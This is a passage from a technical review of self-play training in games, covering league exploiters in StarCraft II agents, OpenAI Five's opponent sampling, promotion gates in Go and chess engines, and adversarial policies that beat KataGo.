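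The two projects also differ on league exploiters. Han and colleagues removed them because they were too weak, and conjectured that extra games against past versions would help as much. In AlphaStar, adding league exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 131 Elo points. The conjecture could still hold at smaller scale, but Han and colleagues did not test it.

### When exploiters stop winning

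In AlphaStar's league, the main exploiters became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues saw a similar decline when they re-implemented the system, but they attribute it to the exploiters. An exploiter restarts from the imitation network and searches freely, so as the main agent improves, it becomes less likely to find a weakness, even if one exists.

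Their own system, ROA-Star, gives exploiters more direction. Some start from a copy of the latest main agent and perfect one strategy that the agent already wins with. Others start from the imitation network and learn a human strategy that the main agent plays badly. ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict what the opponent is building and rewards them for scouting that improves the prediction.

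Huang and colleagues trained both systems for ten days with the same resources, then had every pair of agents from the two leagues play 100 games.

| Result of the ten-day main agent | AlphaStar re-implementation | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate against both leagues | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |

The re-implemented AlphaStar agent won 70% of its games on average but almost none against its worst opponent. So the declining success of its exploiters was poor evidence that it had no weaknesses left. The original AlphaStar may have been less fragile, because it trained for longer and with more computation.

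The improvement came from opponent prediction and scouting as well as better exploiters. In shorter, five-day runs, the AlphaStar re-implementation's lowest win rate against other main agents was 6%. This rose to 21% with the new exploiters alone, 19% with opponent prediction and scouting alone, and 50% with both. Agents with opponent prediction won 52% of games against a test opponent that specialised in Stalkers, compared with 22% without it. As with the robot prey that lacked rear-facing sensors, some of the losses came from missing information about the opponent, which a larger pool of opponents can't provide by itself.

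ROA-Star then played 20 games against each of three professional players. It won 12 against one and 10 against each of the other two. It led all three early on, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players didn't find a strategy that could beat it consistently. That is true over the full 20 games, but the two players who tied 10–10 after trailing early must have won most of their later games, so a longer series might have ended differently.

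Huang and colleagues' own comparison suggests that ROA-Star used roughly four to seven times fewer resources per agent than AlphaStar, a smaller saving than the "orders of magnitude" they claim. Each agent needed 64 graphics processors instead of 256 cores of Google's specialised chips, and ran 2,400 games at once instead of 16,000, but it needed slightly more ordinary processors.

StarCraft Commander (SCC), a 2021 system, used carefully filtered human games and a smaller network than AlphaStar's, and it branched off new main agents to learn particular strategies. SCC performed comparably to professionals, but it acted much faster than humans can, so its results are difficult to compare with AlphaStar's.

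### OpenAI Five's past opponents

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five heroes. OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on its team with copies of one network and trained for ten months without human games or exploiters. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. It played a fifth of its training games against past versions of itself, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains how it chose among them.

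Each past version i has a quality score q_i, and its probability p_i of being the next past opponent is proportional to e^(q_i). If the current agent loses to it, the score stays the same. If the current agent wins, the score changes to

q_i − η/(N p_i),

where N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. Every ten iterations, the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest already there.

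The division by p_i compensates for how rarely an opponent plays. If the agent beats version i with probability x_i, the average drop in that version's score per game against the pool is

p_i × x_i × η/(N p_i) = ηx_i/N.

Easy opponents therefore lose score faster than difficult ones, regardless of how often each one plays. When the agent improves quickly, old versions soon almost disappear from training. Later in training, when OpenAI Five was improving more slowly, its opponents came from a much longer stretch of its history.

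PFSP uses the current win rate, whereas this rule depends on accumulated wins, and its scores never rise. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's score stops falling while the others continue to fall. It can take a very long time for the version to be chosen often again. Suppose the pool has 1,000 versions and one is chosen a thousandth as often as it would be under uniform sampling, so that N p_i = 0.001. A single win against it lowers its score by 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen again. Even if the agent won every game, it would take about a million games for the other scores to fall by the same amount. The published rule is therefore better at avoiding wasted games than at finding forgotten skills.

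The paper explains the 80/20 split but doesn't compare it with other splits. It reports experiments on batch size, the age of training data, exploration and the number of available heroes. It acknowledges that experiments of this size were too expensive to test every detail, and that some large choices were made for historical reasons. OpenAI Five's success shows that the split was compatible with very strong play, but not whether 0% or 50% would have been worse.

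The project's usual measure of progress also wasn't designed to detect forgetting. The developers rated each new version against a fixed set of 83 agents, mostly past versions of OpenAI Five, but tried to skip any that they expected it to beat more than 85% of the time. If a new version had forgotten how to beat an old, much weaker one, they would usually have skipped the games that could reveal this.

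OpenAI Five faced a better test in a four-day public event, where 3,193 human teams played it 7,257 times. OpenAI held the event partly to find out whether creative opponents could exploit the agent consistently. Only 29 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. Human players abandoned 3,140 games, which counted as wins for OpenAI Five, and it won 99% of the rest. At least one team won more than once, which could mean that the team had found a repeatable weakness or that it was very good.

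When OpenAI trained a second Dota 2 agent from scratch, its rating against the reference agents fell after it began to use Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that enemies can pick up. With the item banned, the rating kept improving. OpenAI's paper suggests that the item made rewards more variable and so harder to predict. If so, an agent's rating can fall in self-play because of the learning algorithm itself, without cycling or forgetting.

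### Smaller pools and no pool at all

Later projects have used prioritised sampling without the rest of the league. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a fighting-game benchmark, trains a PFSP agent against its latest version in 80% of games and against older checkpoints from a limited store in the rest. It weights these checkpoints by (1 − x)^0.5, which spreads games much more evenly than the square does. In the three-opponent example, the shares would be 12%, 38% and 50%.

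*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses x(1 − x) but spreads 10% of the games evenly over the pool. This partly fixes the blind spot described above, because even an opponent that always wins gets some games. The pool holds one strong fixed agent and at most eight snapshots of the learner. When a ninth arrives, the system usually removes the snapshot that the learner beats most often. That saves games in the short term, but if the learner later forgets how to beat the removed snapshot, the pool will have no opponent to retrain it against.

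*Minimax Exploiter* (2023) builds on the league with a method designed to train exploiters on less data. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a full league with simpler methods in Street Fighter. Agents that trained only against each other's latest versions levelled off and oscillated around their peak Elo, while those using fictitious self-play, PSRO and the league kept improving. The oscillation is consistent with cycling, though unstable learning could also cause it. The league's main exploiters beat all the earlier main agents with high probability, but the league needed about 700 million training steps, compared with about 250 million for PSRO.

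Training against a pool of past opponents isn't always worthwhile. In the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training against the current policy worked slightly better than sampling old checkpoints. It attributes this to games wasted on mistakes that the agent already knew how to punish, and suggests that old opponents might help in longer training. In the AlphaStar ablation, fictitious self-play also learned more slowly than the other methods.

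*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether a real-time strategy game needs a pool at all. Its agent trains only against the current policy and is rewarded only for the final result. The game hides information but is simple enough to train an agent on one graphics processor. Strong play would show that an agent can reach a high level in such a game without a league, but not that it had kept its old skills, since naive self-play in StarCraft II reached nearly the highest Elo but had by far the lowest minimum win rate.

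## Testing new networks before promotion in Go and chess

In self-play, a weak network can produce bad training data for later networks. Gating is meant to prevent this by requiring each new network to pass a test match before it generates data. Go and chess programs have used strict gates, loose gates and no gate.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate and its removal

AlphaGo Zero's trainer updated the network continuously and produced a candidate every 1,000 training steps. According to *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), the candidate played 400 games against the network then generating the training games, and replaced it if it won at least 55% of them. If the candidate failed, the old network kept generating games while the trainer continued updating the weights, so a later candidate could still pass.

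AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), has no gate. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) confirm that a new AlphaGo Zero network had to win 55% of its games against the current best network to replace it. They explain that AlphaZero instead keeps a single network, whose latest weights always generate the next games. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. A program can therefore become very strong without a gate, but the match doesn't show that removing the gate helped, because AlphaZero also trained on different hardware and didn't use rotated and reflected boards as extra training data.

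AlphaGo Zero generated about seven games per training step, or 7,000 between candidates, so a 400-game test match added only about 6% to the number of games played. Delay can be a bigger drawback than the extra games, because if ten candidates in a row fail, the next 70,000 games come from a network older than the one being trained.

If new networks are not tested before promotion, a weak network that stays in use for 1,000 steps supplies 7,000 of the latest 500,000 games. That is 1.4% of the data the trainer samples from, so an occasional bad network is a small problem. A long decline is more serious, because ten weak networks in a row supply 14%.

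### How often a match gives the wrong answer

If a candidate is exactly as strong as the current network, it wins 200 of 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It reaches the required 220 about 2.6% of the time. That is a low error rate for one match, but a project tests many candidates. If 20 of them are no better than the current network, the probability that at least one passes is

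1 − (1 − 0.026)^20 ≈ 41%.

This treats the matches as independent, although successive candidates have similar weights.

Two other projects used looser gates. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program that required a new network to win 100 of 200 games. On 29 March 2018, Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that applies AlphaZero's method to chess, began accepting new networks up to 50 Elo points weaker than the current one (Linscott, 2018, *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*). A 50-point deficit corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(50/400)), or about 43%.

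The table gives the probability that a candidate passes each gate. The probabilities for Leela Chess Zero are calculated for an assumed 500 games without draws, because the number of games varied.

| Candidate's true win rate | Elo difference | AlphaGo Zero (220 of 400) | KataGo (100 of 200) | Leela Chess Zero (−50 Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −70 | about 0% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 45% | −35 | less than 0.01% | 9% | 83% |
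| 50% | 0 | 2.6% | 53% | 99.9% |
| 52% | +14 | 12% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | +35 | 52% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

AlphaGo Zero's promotion test almost never passed a weaker network, but it rejected most small improvements. A candidate that was 14 Elo points stronger failed seven times out of eight. Training continued after a failure, so small improvements could add up until a later candidate passed. KataGo's test passed most small improvements immediately and still rejected nearly every network that was 70 Elo points weaker.

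### Leela Zero's sequential test

Leela Zero, a crowd-sourced reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, kept the 55% threshold but used a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which can end a match early. The test compares two hypotheses about the candidate's true win rate. Suppose they are 50% and 55%. After W wins and L losses, the score of the test is

W × ln(0.55/0.50) + L × ln(0.45/0.50),

which is the logarithm of how much more likely these results are at 55% than at 50%. Each win adds 0.095 and each loss subtracts 0.105. If the project accepts a 5% error rate in each direction, the candidate passes at +2.94 and fails at −2.94. A candidate that has won only 37 of its first 100 games has a score of −3.1, so the match can stop and the volunteers' computers can do something more useful.

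In August 2019, a poster in Vargo's forum thread *LZ's progression* noticed that Leela Zero's match list contained the same pair of networks twice, with the same time stamp. The match was listed once as a pass, with 390 wins to 318 (55.08%), and once as a fail, with 498 wins to 425 (53.95%). Another poster said the double entry came from a server error that the project had since fixed.

The error shows how little evidence separates a pass from a fail, though not how the gate normally worked. If the longer match included all the games of the shorter one, the extra 215 games split 108 to 107. The 95% margin of error is 3.7 percentage points for the shorter match and 3.2 for the longer one, so a true win rate anywhere from 52% to 57% would fit both results. A candidate this close to the threshold can pass or fail depending on how many games are counted.

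### The dispute over promoting weaker networks

Leela Chess Zero had previously promoted a new network only if it scored above 55%. Linscott described the new rule as basically promoting every network, with some protection against large regressions, and admitted that it was still not statistically sound. Users immediately asked why a network that had just scored 18 points below its predecessor should replace it.

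One explanation was that the difference was within the noise. Another was that a gate delays feedback. When a network has just learned to prefer a certain move, its training games should include that move soon, so that the results can confirm or correct the preference.

Supporters also argued that a network sometimes has to get worse in training before it can get better. One contributor compared the network to a climber who can see only a short distance and takes only uphill steps, and so can get stuck on a small hill (a local optimum). This argument is weaker against a gate like AlphaGo Zero's, because training continued even when candidates failed. But the last promoted network still generated the training games, and if it was stuck at a local optimum, those games would tend to pull the network being trained back towards it.

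Critics worried that losses could add up. Three recently promoted networks had lost 46, 28 and 18 points in their matches, for a total of 92, although the rule would have rejected a single network that was 56 points worse. The rule limits the loss at each promotion but not the total, so ten networks could each lose 49 points and still be promoted.

It is hard to establish how much of that 92-point loss was real. In a 500-game match between equal players with no draws, the standard error is about 16 Elo points. A loss of 18 points could easily be chance, but a loss of 46 is almost three standard errors, and the total of 92 is more than three times its own standard error. These figures assume independent games, and the games probably weren't independent, because the matches kept repeating a few openings. Chance is also harder to rule out because the critic had picked out a bad stretch of the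 run.

Lyudmil Antonov, a statistician in the discussion, pointed to three dips in the project's progress graph. Recovering from them had taken about 30 networks in total. Leela Zero's graph had no dips, but it included only networks that had won their promotion matches, so it could hardly go down even if the program became weaker. Antonov also acknowledged that progress had slowed before the rule changed.

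Dorus Peelen suggested using a strict test to select the best network for playing matches, but letting almost every new network generate training games. This is sensible because releasing a weak network directly harms its users, while letting one generate games for a short time affects only a small part of the training data.

On 7 April, a user asked why network 102 was in use although it was more than 100 points weaker than network 101. Linscott lowered the limit to −150 points, an expected score of about 30%, explaining that matches usually contained only one opening and so weren't representative. Such unreliable measurements could also have caused good networks to be rejected.

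### Why summed ratings mislead

Both projects graphed progress by adding up the rating differences between successive networks. On Leela Chess Zero's graph, network 92 had 4564 points, 130 fewer than the older network 83, which had 4694. But when the two played each other, network 92 came out 20 points ahead.

Another volunteer then tested network 94 against network 83, starting from a set of prepared openings. After 64 games, network 94 was about 40 points behind. The standard error after 64 games without draws is about 43 points, so this result is almost no evidence of which network was stronger. The match in which network 92 was ahead isn't strong evidence either. One participant asked for its error bars, but nobody gave them. Even with 500 independent games, the 95% margin of error would be about 30 points.

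The disagreement between the graph and the direct match is more informative. The graph's figure was the sum of the strength differences measured in five consecutive matches. If each of these matches and the direct match had 500 independent games, a gap of 150 points between the two estimates would be almost four standard errors. Michel Van den Bergh, another participant, gave a likely reason for the gap. Each match measured the difference in strength for only a few openings, and the openings the networks usually played changed during training, so the graph added together improvements in different openings.

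Van den Bergh also objected to using the same matches for gating and for measuring progress. Even if all candidates were equally strong, half would win their matches by chance, and a project that promoted only the winners would appear to improve steadily.

This selection effect is large under a 55% gate. A candidate that is no better than the current network passes only by luck, and those that pass score about 55.8% on average. Each such promotion adds about 40 points to the graph, although the new network is no stronger. A poster in Vargo's thread *LZ's progression* (2018) made the same point with a faulty program that plays at random with every network, whose graph would still climb. Vargo expected the climb to be almost non-existent, but with a pass rate of 2.6%, the graph would gain about 40 points for every 39 candidates tested.

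Eleven promotions took Leela Zero from one network in April 2018 to another in mid-May, with the winners scoring between 54% and 59% in the promotion matches. Vargo multiplied the winning odds from these matches, which is equivalent to adding Elo differences. By this calculation, the newest network should have beaten the oldest in 93% of games, a lead of about 456 Elo points. Vargo reported that it won a direct match by only 78 to 22, a lead of about 220 points.

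Vargo mainly blamed the small size of the direct match. But if the true win rate were 93%, a score of 78 or lower in 100 games would happen less than once in a million matches. Uncertainty in the 11 promotion matches could explain part of the gap, and selection could explain nearly all of it. The direct match implies an average gain of 20 points per promotion. Candidates that are truly 20 points better and pass a 400-game match will show an average gain of about 44 points in that match, close to the chain's average of 41. So the gap is not evidence that the networks were cycling.

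The same problem appeared in August 2019, when network 239 scored only 53% in 400 games against network 230. If each of the nine promotions between them had added even the 35 points that a 55% score implies, network 239 would have scored about 86%. Network 240 scored 56% and 58% in two matches against network 230. Leela Zero was still improving, but much more slowly than its graph implied. The graph eventually reached 13,400 points, according to the *Leela Zero progress thread*.

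There are reasons besides selection to distrust a chain of matches. In May 2018, a Go network from Facebook's ELF OpenGo project won 93% of its games against Leela Zero's network 132. Network 136 was supposedly 150 points stronger, which should have reduced ELF's win rate to about 85%, but ELF won 94%. The improvement may have worked mainly against Leela Zero's own earlier networks, a form of opponent overfitting. A poster in the thread also suggested chance and a recent change to the training settings as explanations, and four promotions are too few to tell which is right.

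Wu avoided the chain when comparing KataGo with Leela Zero. He took roughly every fifth Leela Zero network, had each pair less than 35 versions apart play about 45 games, and fitted one set of ratings to all the results. None of these games decided whether a network was promoted, so the selection effect disappears. The ratings can still hide cycles, but the many overlapping pairings make it much harder for errors to accumulate in one direction.

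### What a promotion match leaves out

A promotion test that compares each new network only with the last one would not stop cycling, even if it had no random error. In rock-paper-scissors, each new throw could beat the previous one in all 400 test games and be promoted. A perfect score has no finite Elo difference, so suppose instead that three styles form a cycle in which each beats the next in 60% of games. Each promotion then adds about 70 points to the program's rating. After 30 promotions, the program is back at its original style with a rating about 2,100 points higher.

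A poster in the 2018 thread described how a cycle could arise in Go. One network might be bad at ladders, which are long sequences of forced moves that can run across the board. Another might be bad at races to capture, and a third might have the best overall judgement of positions. Each could beat one of the others more than 55% of the time. The example is hypothetical, and the Leela Zero results above don't show such a cycle.

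Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training games as coming from "the best player from all previous iterations", but each candidate played only the current champion. Calling the champion the best therefore assumes, as naive self-play does, that a network that beats the latest champion would also beat the earlier ones. Participants in the thread suggested also testing candidates against several previous champions, perhaps the last three or four. This would reveal a cycle of three but could miss a skill lost 20 promotions ago. A full tournament between checkpoints is a better test for such losses.

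A match also can't reveal a weakness that neither network exploits, such as the ones that attackers later found in KataGo. Resignation can hide other weaknesses. Minigo, an open reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, let its networks resign most lost games early. Its run log, *Results*, warns that the program forgets how to play the endgame unless it plays some games to the end. This happens because late positions disappear from the training data, not because of the opponent. KataGo plays all its training games to the end, but allowed resignation in gate matches once both networks gave the same side less than a 5% chance of winning for five turns. If both networks misjudged an ending in the same way, the game could stop before the mistake affected the result.

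The amount of search matters as well. KataGo's gate matches used 300 search nodes per move at first and 400 later, while Wu compared finished networks with other programs at 1,600. A network that is better with a small search may not be better with a large one. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested three late checkpoints against the chess engine Stockfish:

| Checkpoint | Elo with 64 searches per move | Elo with 400 searches per move |
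|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2331 | 2710 |
| 960 | 2335 | 2714 |
| 1020 | 2347 | 2658 |

The last checkpoint was the strongest with the small search and the weakest with the large one. But each rating comes from only 100 games, and the 52-point drop from the first checkpoint to the last with the large search is about 1.4 standard errors. The table illustrates the risk, but it isn't good evidence of a real reversal.

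### Large swings without a gate

Like AlphaZero, ELF OpenGo promoted new networks without testing them first. Its main run lasted 16 days and produced about 20 million games. Tian and colleagues played its checkpoints against three versions of an earlier ELF network, the strongest of which had beaten top professionals 20–0. The new network became stronger overall, but its win rates varied widely from one checkpoint to another, even against the weakest version. To their surprise, the swings did not shrink when they lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights.

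Some of these losses did not show up in ratings summed along the run. Tian and colleagues compared a summed rating with Nash averaging, which rates each checkpoint against an equilibrium mixture of all the checkpoints. The summed rating rose fairly steadily, but Nash averaging showed a drop between steps 300,000 and 400,000.

They also measured the network's skill at ladders on 100 test positions. It generally improved while the learning rate stayed the same, got worse after each reduction, and then recovered. This is clearer evidence of forgetting than a lost match, because the test positions stayed the same. A gate might have kept some of these checkpoints from generating games, but only if their trouble with ladders had made them lose enough games against the previous network.

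Tian and colleagues chose their final network by comparing checkpoints with one another, and the one they chose came from step 1.29 million of a 1.5-million-step run. This is close to Peelen's suggestion, with every network generating games and a separate comparison determining which one to release.

Minigo's developers also skipped the test matches. Their tenth version produced 865 networks and 22 million games in about two weeks. They noted that strength varied a lot between successive networks and that the variation seemed to grow as training went on. They did not know whether the cause was larger training batches, more games per network, both or neither.

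A gate might have limited the damage in an earlier Minigo run. Soon after the developers cut the learning rate, performance improved dramatically and then lost almost all of that gain. The part of the network that predicts the winner eventually did worse than chance on games held out from training. The developers restarted from network 173, from before progress flattened out, and later returned to it again. These rollbacks were a slow, manual form of gating. An automatic gate would have reacted sooner, but it would not have fixed the overfitting, which came from the training process. Minigo eventually became strong without a gate. According to *Minigo*, the project's paper, ten days of training on 800 of Google's specialised chips produced a network that played evenly with Leela Zero.

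### The one direct comparison

Tian and colleagues also trained two small networks from scratch for 12 hours, one with AlphaGo Zero's process and the other with AlphaZero's. The AlphaZero-style network won all 100 games between the two. They suggest that the AlphaZero process trains faster because its parts don't have to wait for one another.

The 100–0 result clearly shows which network was stronger. But each kind of training was run only once, and the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect from the rest of the training process. Twelve hours is also early in training, when most new networks are probably better than their predecessors and a gate mainly adds delay. The large swings in the main ELF run continued long after that stage. The result is therefore good evidence against a slow gate at the start of training, but weak evidence about a fast gate near the end.

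KataGo's gate was fast by comparison and used two of the project's 28 graphics processors. Each candidate was a weighted average of recent snapshots of the network, which probably smoothed out some of the swings between snapshots before the match began. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, but Wu had changed many other parts of the training process. He measured the effects of six of these changes by removing them one at a time, but he did not test gating this way.

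A developer could test what a gate contributes late in training by starting several pairs of runs from the same strong network, with a gate in only one run of each pair. Both runs would need the same total computation, including test matches. The final networks could play each other, their own old checkpoints and programs from other projects. If the gated networks beat their old checkpoints more reliably than the ungated networks did, but did no better against other projects' programs, the gate would have protected old skills without making the program stronger overall.

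## Attacks that find counter-strategies self-play never learned

Promotion matches and checkpoint tournaments miss any weakness that no network in the run exploits. Nolfi and Floreano, and later Savcı, looked for such weaknesses by freezing a finished agent (the victim) and training a new opponent (the attacker) solely to beat it. Researchers have used the same method against simulated wrestlers and Go programs.

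### How an attack works

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, use a version of this method that they call victim-play:

1. Freeze the victim's weights and give the attacker random ones.
2. Have the two play each other, and train the attacker only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat the victim instead of imitating it.
3. Start with an early checkpoint of the victim, because a beginner would lose every game to the final one and learn little.
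4. Once the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later checkpoint, and then let the victim search more before each move.

The attacker can query the victim's network on any position but cannot see its weights. During games, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

A high win rate alone doesn't show that the victim has a special weakness, because the attacker may just be the better player. Wang and colleagues therefore also record how much computation the attack needed and how the attacker does against other players. If a third player loses to the victim but beats the attacker, the attacker must be exploiting something specific to the victim. *Reinforcement Learning* recommends using the same attack algorithm and settings when comparing victims.

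### Attacks on simulated robots

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) applied this idea to the wrestling and running robots of Bansal and colleagues. The victims had trained against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, but attackers could still beat them. According to Wang and colleagues, attackers in these games can often win just by getting the victim to change its actions slightly.

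This suggests that a pool of past versions doesn't protect an agent from an opponent outside the pool. But the robots played their games worse than people would, and a robot with poor balance may fall over whenever something unfamiliar happens. They may therefore have lost because they lacked skill in general, rather than because they were missing one counter-strategy.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) presents stronger attacks for two-player competitive games and reports that victims retrained against them also became much more resistant to attacks from other algorithms, though the results in Go are less encouraging.

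### Two attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo's June 2022 network, its strongest at the time. Their first attacker took one corner of the board and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, rated itself far ahead and passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules used for computer Go, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games after training for about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack failed completely once KataGo was given a hand-written rule against passing too early.

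Training a new attacker against this patched KataGo produced the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. The attacker then gradually surrounds the loop from the outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

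The cyclic attack also works against KataGo without the patch. The table shows the results by the number of positions KataGo's search visits before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
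| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo, and played about 1 million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, trained with about half as much computation, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Other programs share the weakness. The attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo without training against either, at settings where both probably play better than any human. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records. He then beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help, and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on a public server. Cross-play between these programs would probably not have revealed the weakness, because none had learned to attack such loops.

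### A ring that the game does not force

The cyclic attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Over more than 2,300 games on a public server, its rank settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The results therefore form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and amateurs beat the attacker. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 Elo points above it, although the attacker loses to people KataGo would easily beat.

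The evidence for this ring has two weaknesses. The attacker's search assumed that its human opponents would reply like KataGo, which may have made it lose some games. The estimate of KataGo's strength relative to humans comes from a chain of ratings and assumes that strong players can be ranked in a single order, which the attack gives reason to doubt. But neither weakness is likely to reverse a result in the ring.

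The ring doesn't mean self-play in Go has to cycle. Go has no chance or hidden information, so with a scoring rule that prevents ties, one colour has a strategy that beats every opponent. To defeat this attack, KataGo only needs to capture the small group inside the loop before the attacker captures the loop. An amateur can do this, and learning to do it wouldn't make KataGo play worse against anyone else. Any trade-off would therefore have to come from the network or its training.

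### Three routes to a missing counter-strategy

KataGo may have learned how to counter the attack and then lost that ability through strategy cycling or forgetting, or it may never have learned because no training opponent made it necessary. Testing old checkpoints against the attack could help distinguish these explanations.

| Route | What would confirm it | Has anyone looked? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped in a cycle | The answer repeatedly appears and disappears, and networks that know it lose to some other style | Partly, for networks from 2023 and 2024 |
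| Forgotten | Early checkpoints know the answer, later ones don't, and retraining restores it without other losses | Partly, for two early checkpoints |
| Never learned | No checkpoint knows the answer, and self-play games rarely require it | Partly, for several attacks |

The best evidence against strategy cycling comes from Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They tested one cyclic attacker against a series of KataGo networks released from March 2023 onwards. It succeeded against all of them until KataGo's developer added positions from the attacker's games to the training data in February 2024. If KataGo had been repeatedly learning and forgetting how to counter the attack, some of the earlier networks should have resisted it. However, the series doesn't cover the first years of KataGo's training, so KataGo could have learned and forgotten the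 defence before March 2023.

If a checkpoint resists one attack, that is weak evidence that it ever learned the right response, and so weak evidence that later checkpoints forgot it. Wang and colleagues' finished attacker did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but badly against a much earlier and smaller network. Their Go expert studied the games and concluded that the early network probably hadn't recognised the trap. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save its stones. The early network also had weaknesses of its own, which the attacker had exploited earlier in its own training.

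The attackers show forgetting more clearly. For much of its training, the passing attacker won over 90% of games against both an older KataGo checkpoint and the latest one. By the end, it still beat the latest nearly every time but won only about 22% of games against the older one. Forgetting describes this better than overfitting, the term Wang and colleagues use, because the attacker had earlier beaten both.

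Several findings support the third route, that KataGo never learned the answer. Loops of this kind are very rare in normal play, and a copy of KataGo that also evaluates a loop as safe has no reason to attack it. Tseng and colleagues also discovered a different attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the resulting positions too, so it is unlikely that KataGo had recently forgotten the answer to that attack.

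*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) tested in small games whether hard-to-reach positions can leave a self-play agent exploitable. The experimenters added a navigation task to Kuhn poker and to Goofspiel, a bidding card game, to make the important decisions harder to reach. Ordinary self-play reached low exploitability in the original games. In Goofspiel, it stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6 with a moderately difficult navigation task and failed entirely with a harder one. Starting some training games from later positions kept exploitability much lower.

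This is direct evidence that self-play can fail because it doesn't reach the right positions, but it doesn't show that KataGo failed for that reason. Changing the starting positions can also cause problems. In a game the experimenters built as a counterexample, relying fully on the added positions led training to the wrong equilibrium.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning as the learner may discourage exploration. They trained a program with a different kind of network from scratch by self-play and found the same weakness. *Beyond the Board* similarly suggests that self-play may reinforce predictable patterns. Without a comparable program trained against more varied opponents, it is hard to tell how much of the weakness comes from self-play and how much from a more general limit of neural networks.

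A more complete test would be fairly easy because KataGo publishes its old networks. A researcher could choose a fixed set of positions with a loop in danger and one clearly correct reply, then record which networks find that reply. The set should also include similar positions where the loop is safe, to distinguish networks that recognize the danger from those that always defend. Counting endangered loops in KataGo's stored self-play games would help show whether the networks ever had an incentive to learn the correct reply during training.

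### KataGo's defences and the attacks that followed

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. KataGo still played both sides, so this changed the positions it saw but not its opponent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a KataGo network that used search. This suggests that KataGo could learn the defence by playing itself once it saw the right positions. It would probably have recovered the same way if it had once known the defence and forgotten it.

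Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the defended networks, and it started winning again. As KataGo's developer added more positions, Tseng and colleagues trained further attackers. The last column of the table includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| KataGo network | Attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's cost compared with KataGo's training |
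|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original cyclic attack | 97% | 4,096 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 47% | 4,096 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Further retrained cyclic attack | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger loop | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |

(The first attack costs 10% here instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training cost.)

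Each defence worked against the attack it was built for. After the developer added positions from both December 2023 attacks, the cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 of its test games. But the May 2024 network still lost most of its games to the larger loop. That attack also worked against older networks. With 65,536 visits per move, the December 2023 network lost 35% of games to it, compared with 27% to the attacker trained specifically against that network. The newer network's weakness therefore did not come from forgetting a skill while learning the latest defence.

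The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so their results don't show how well its current networks would withstand a new attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

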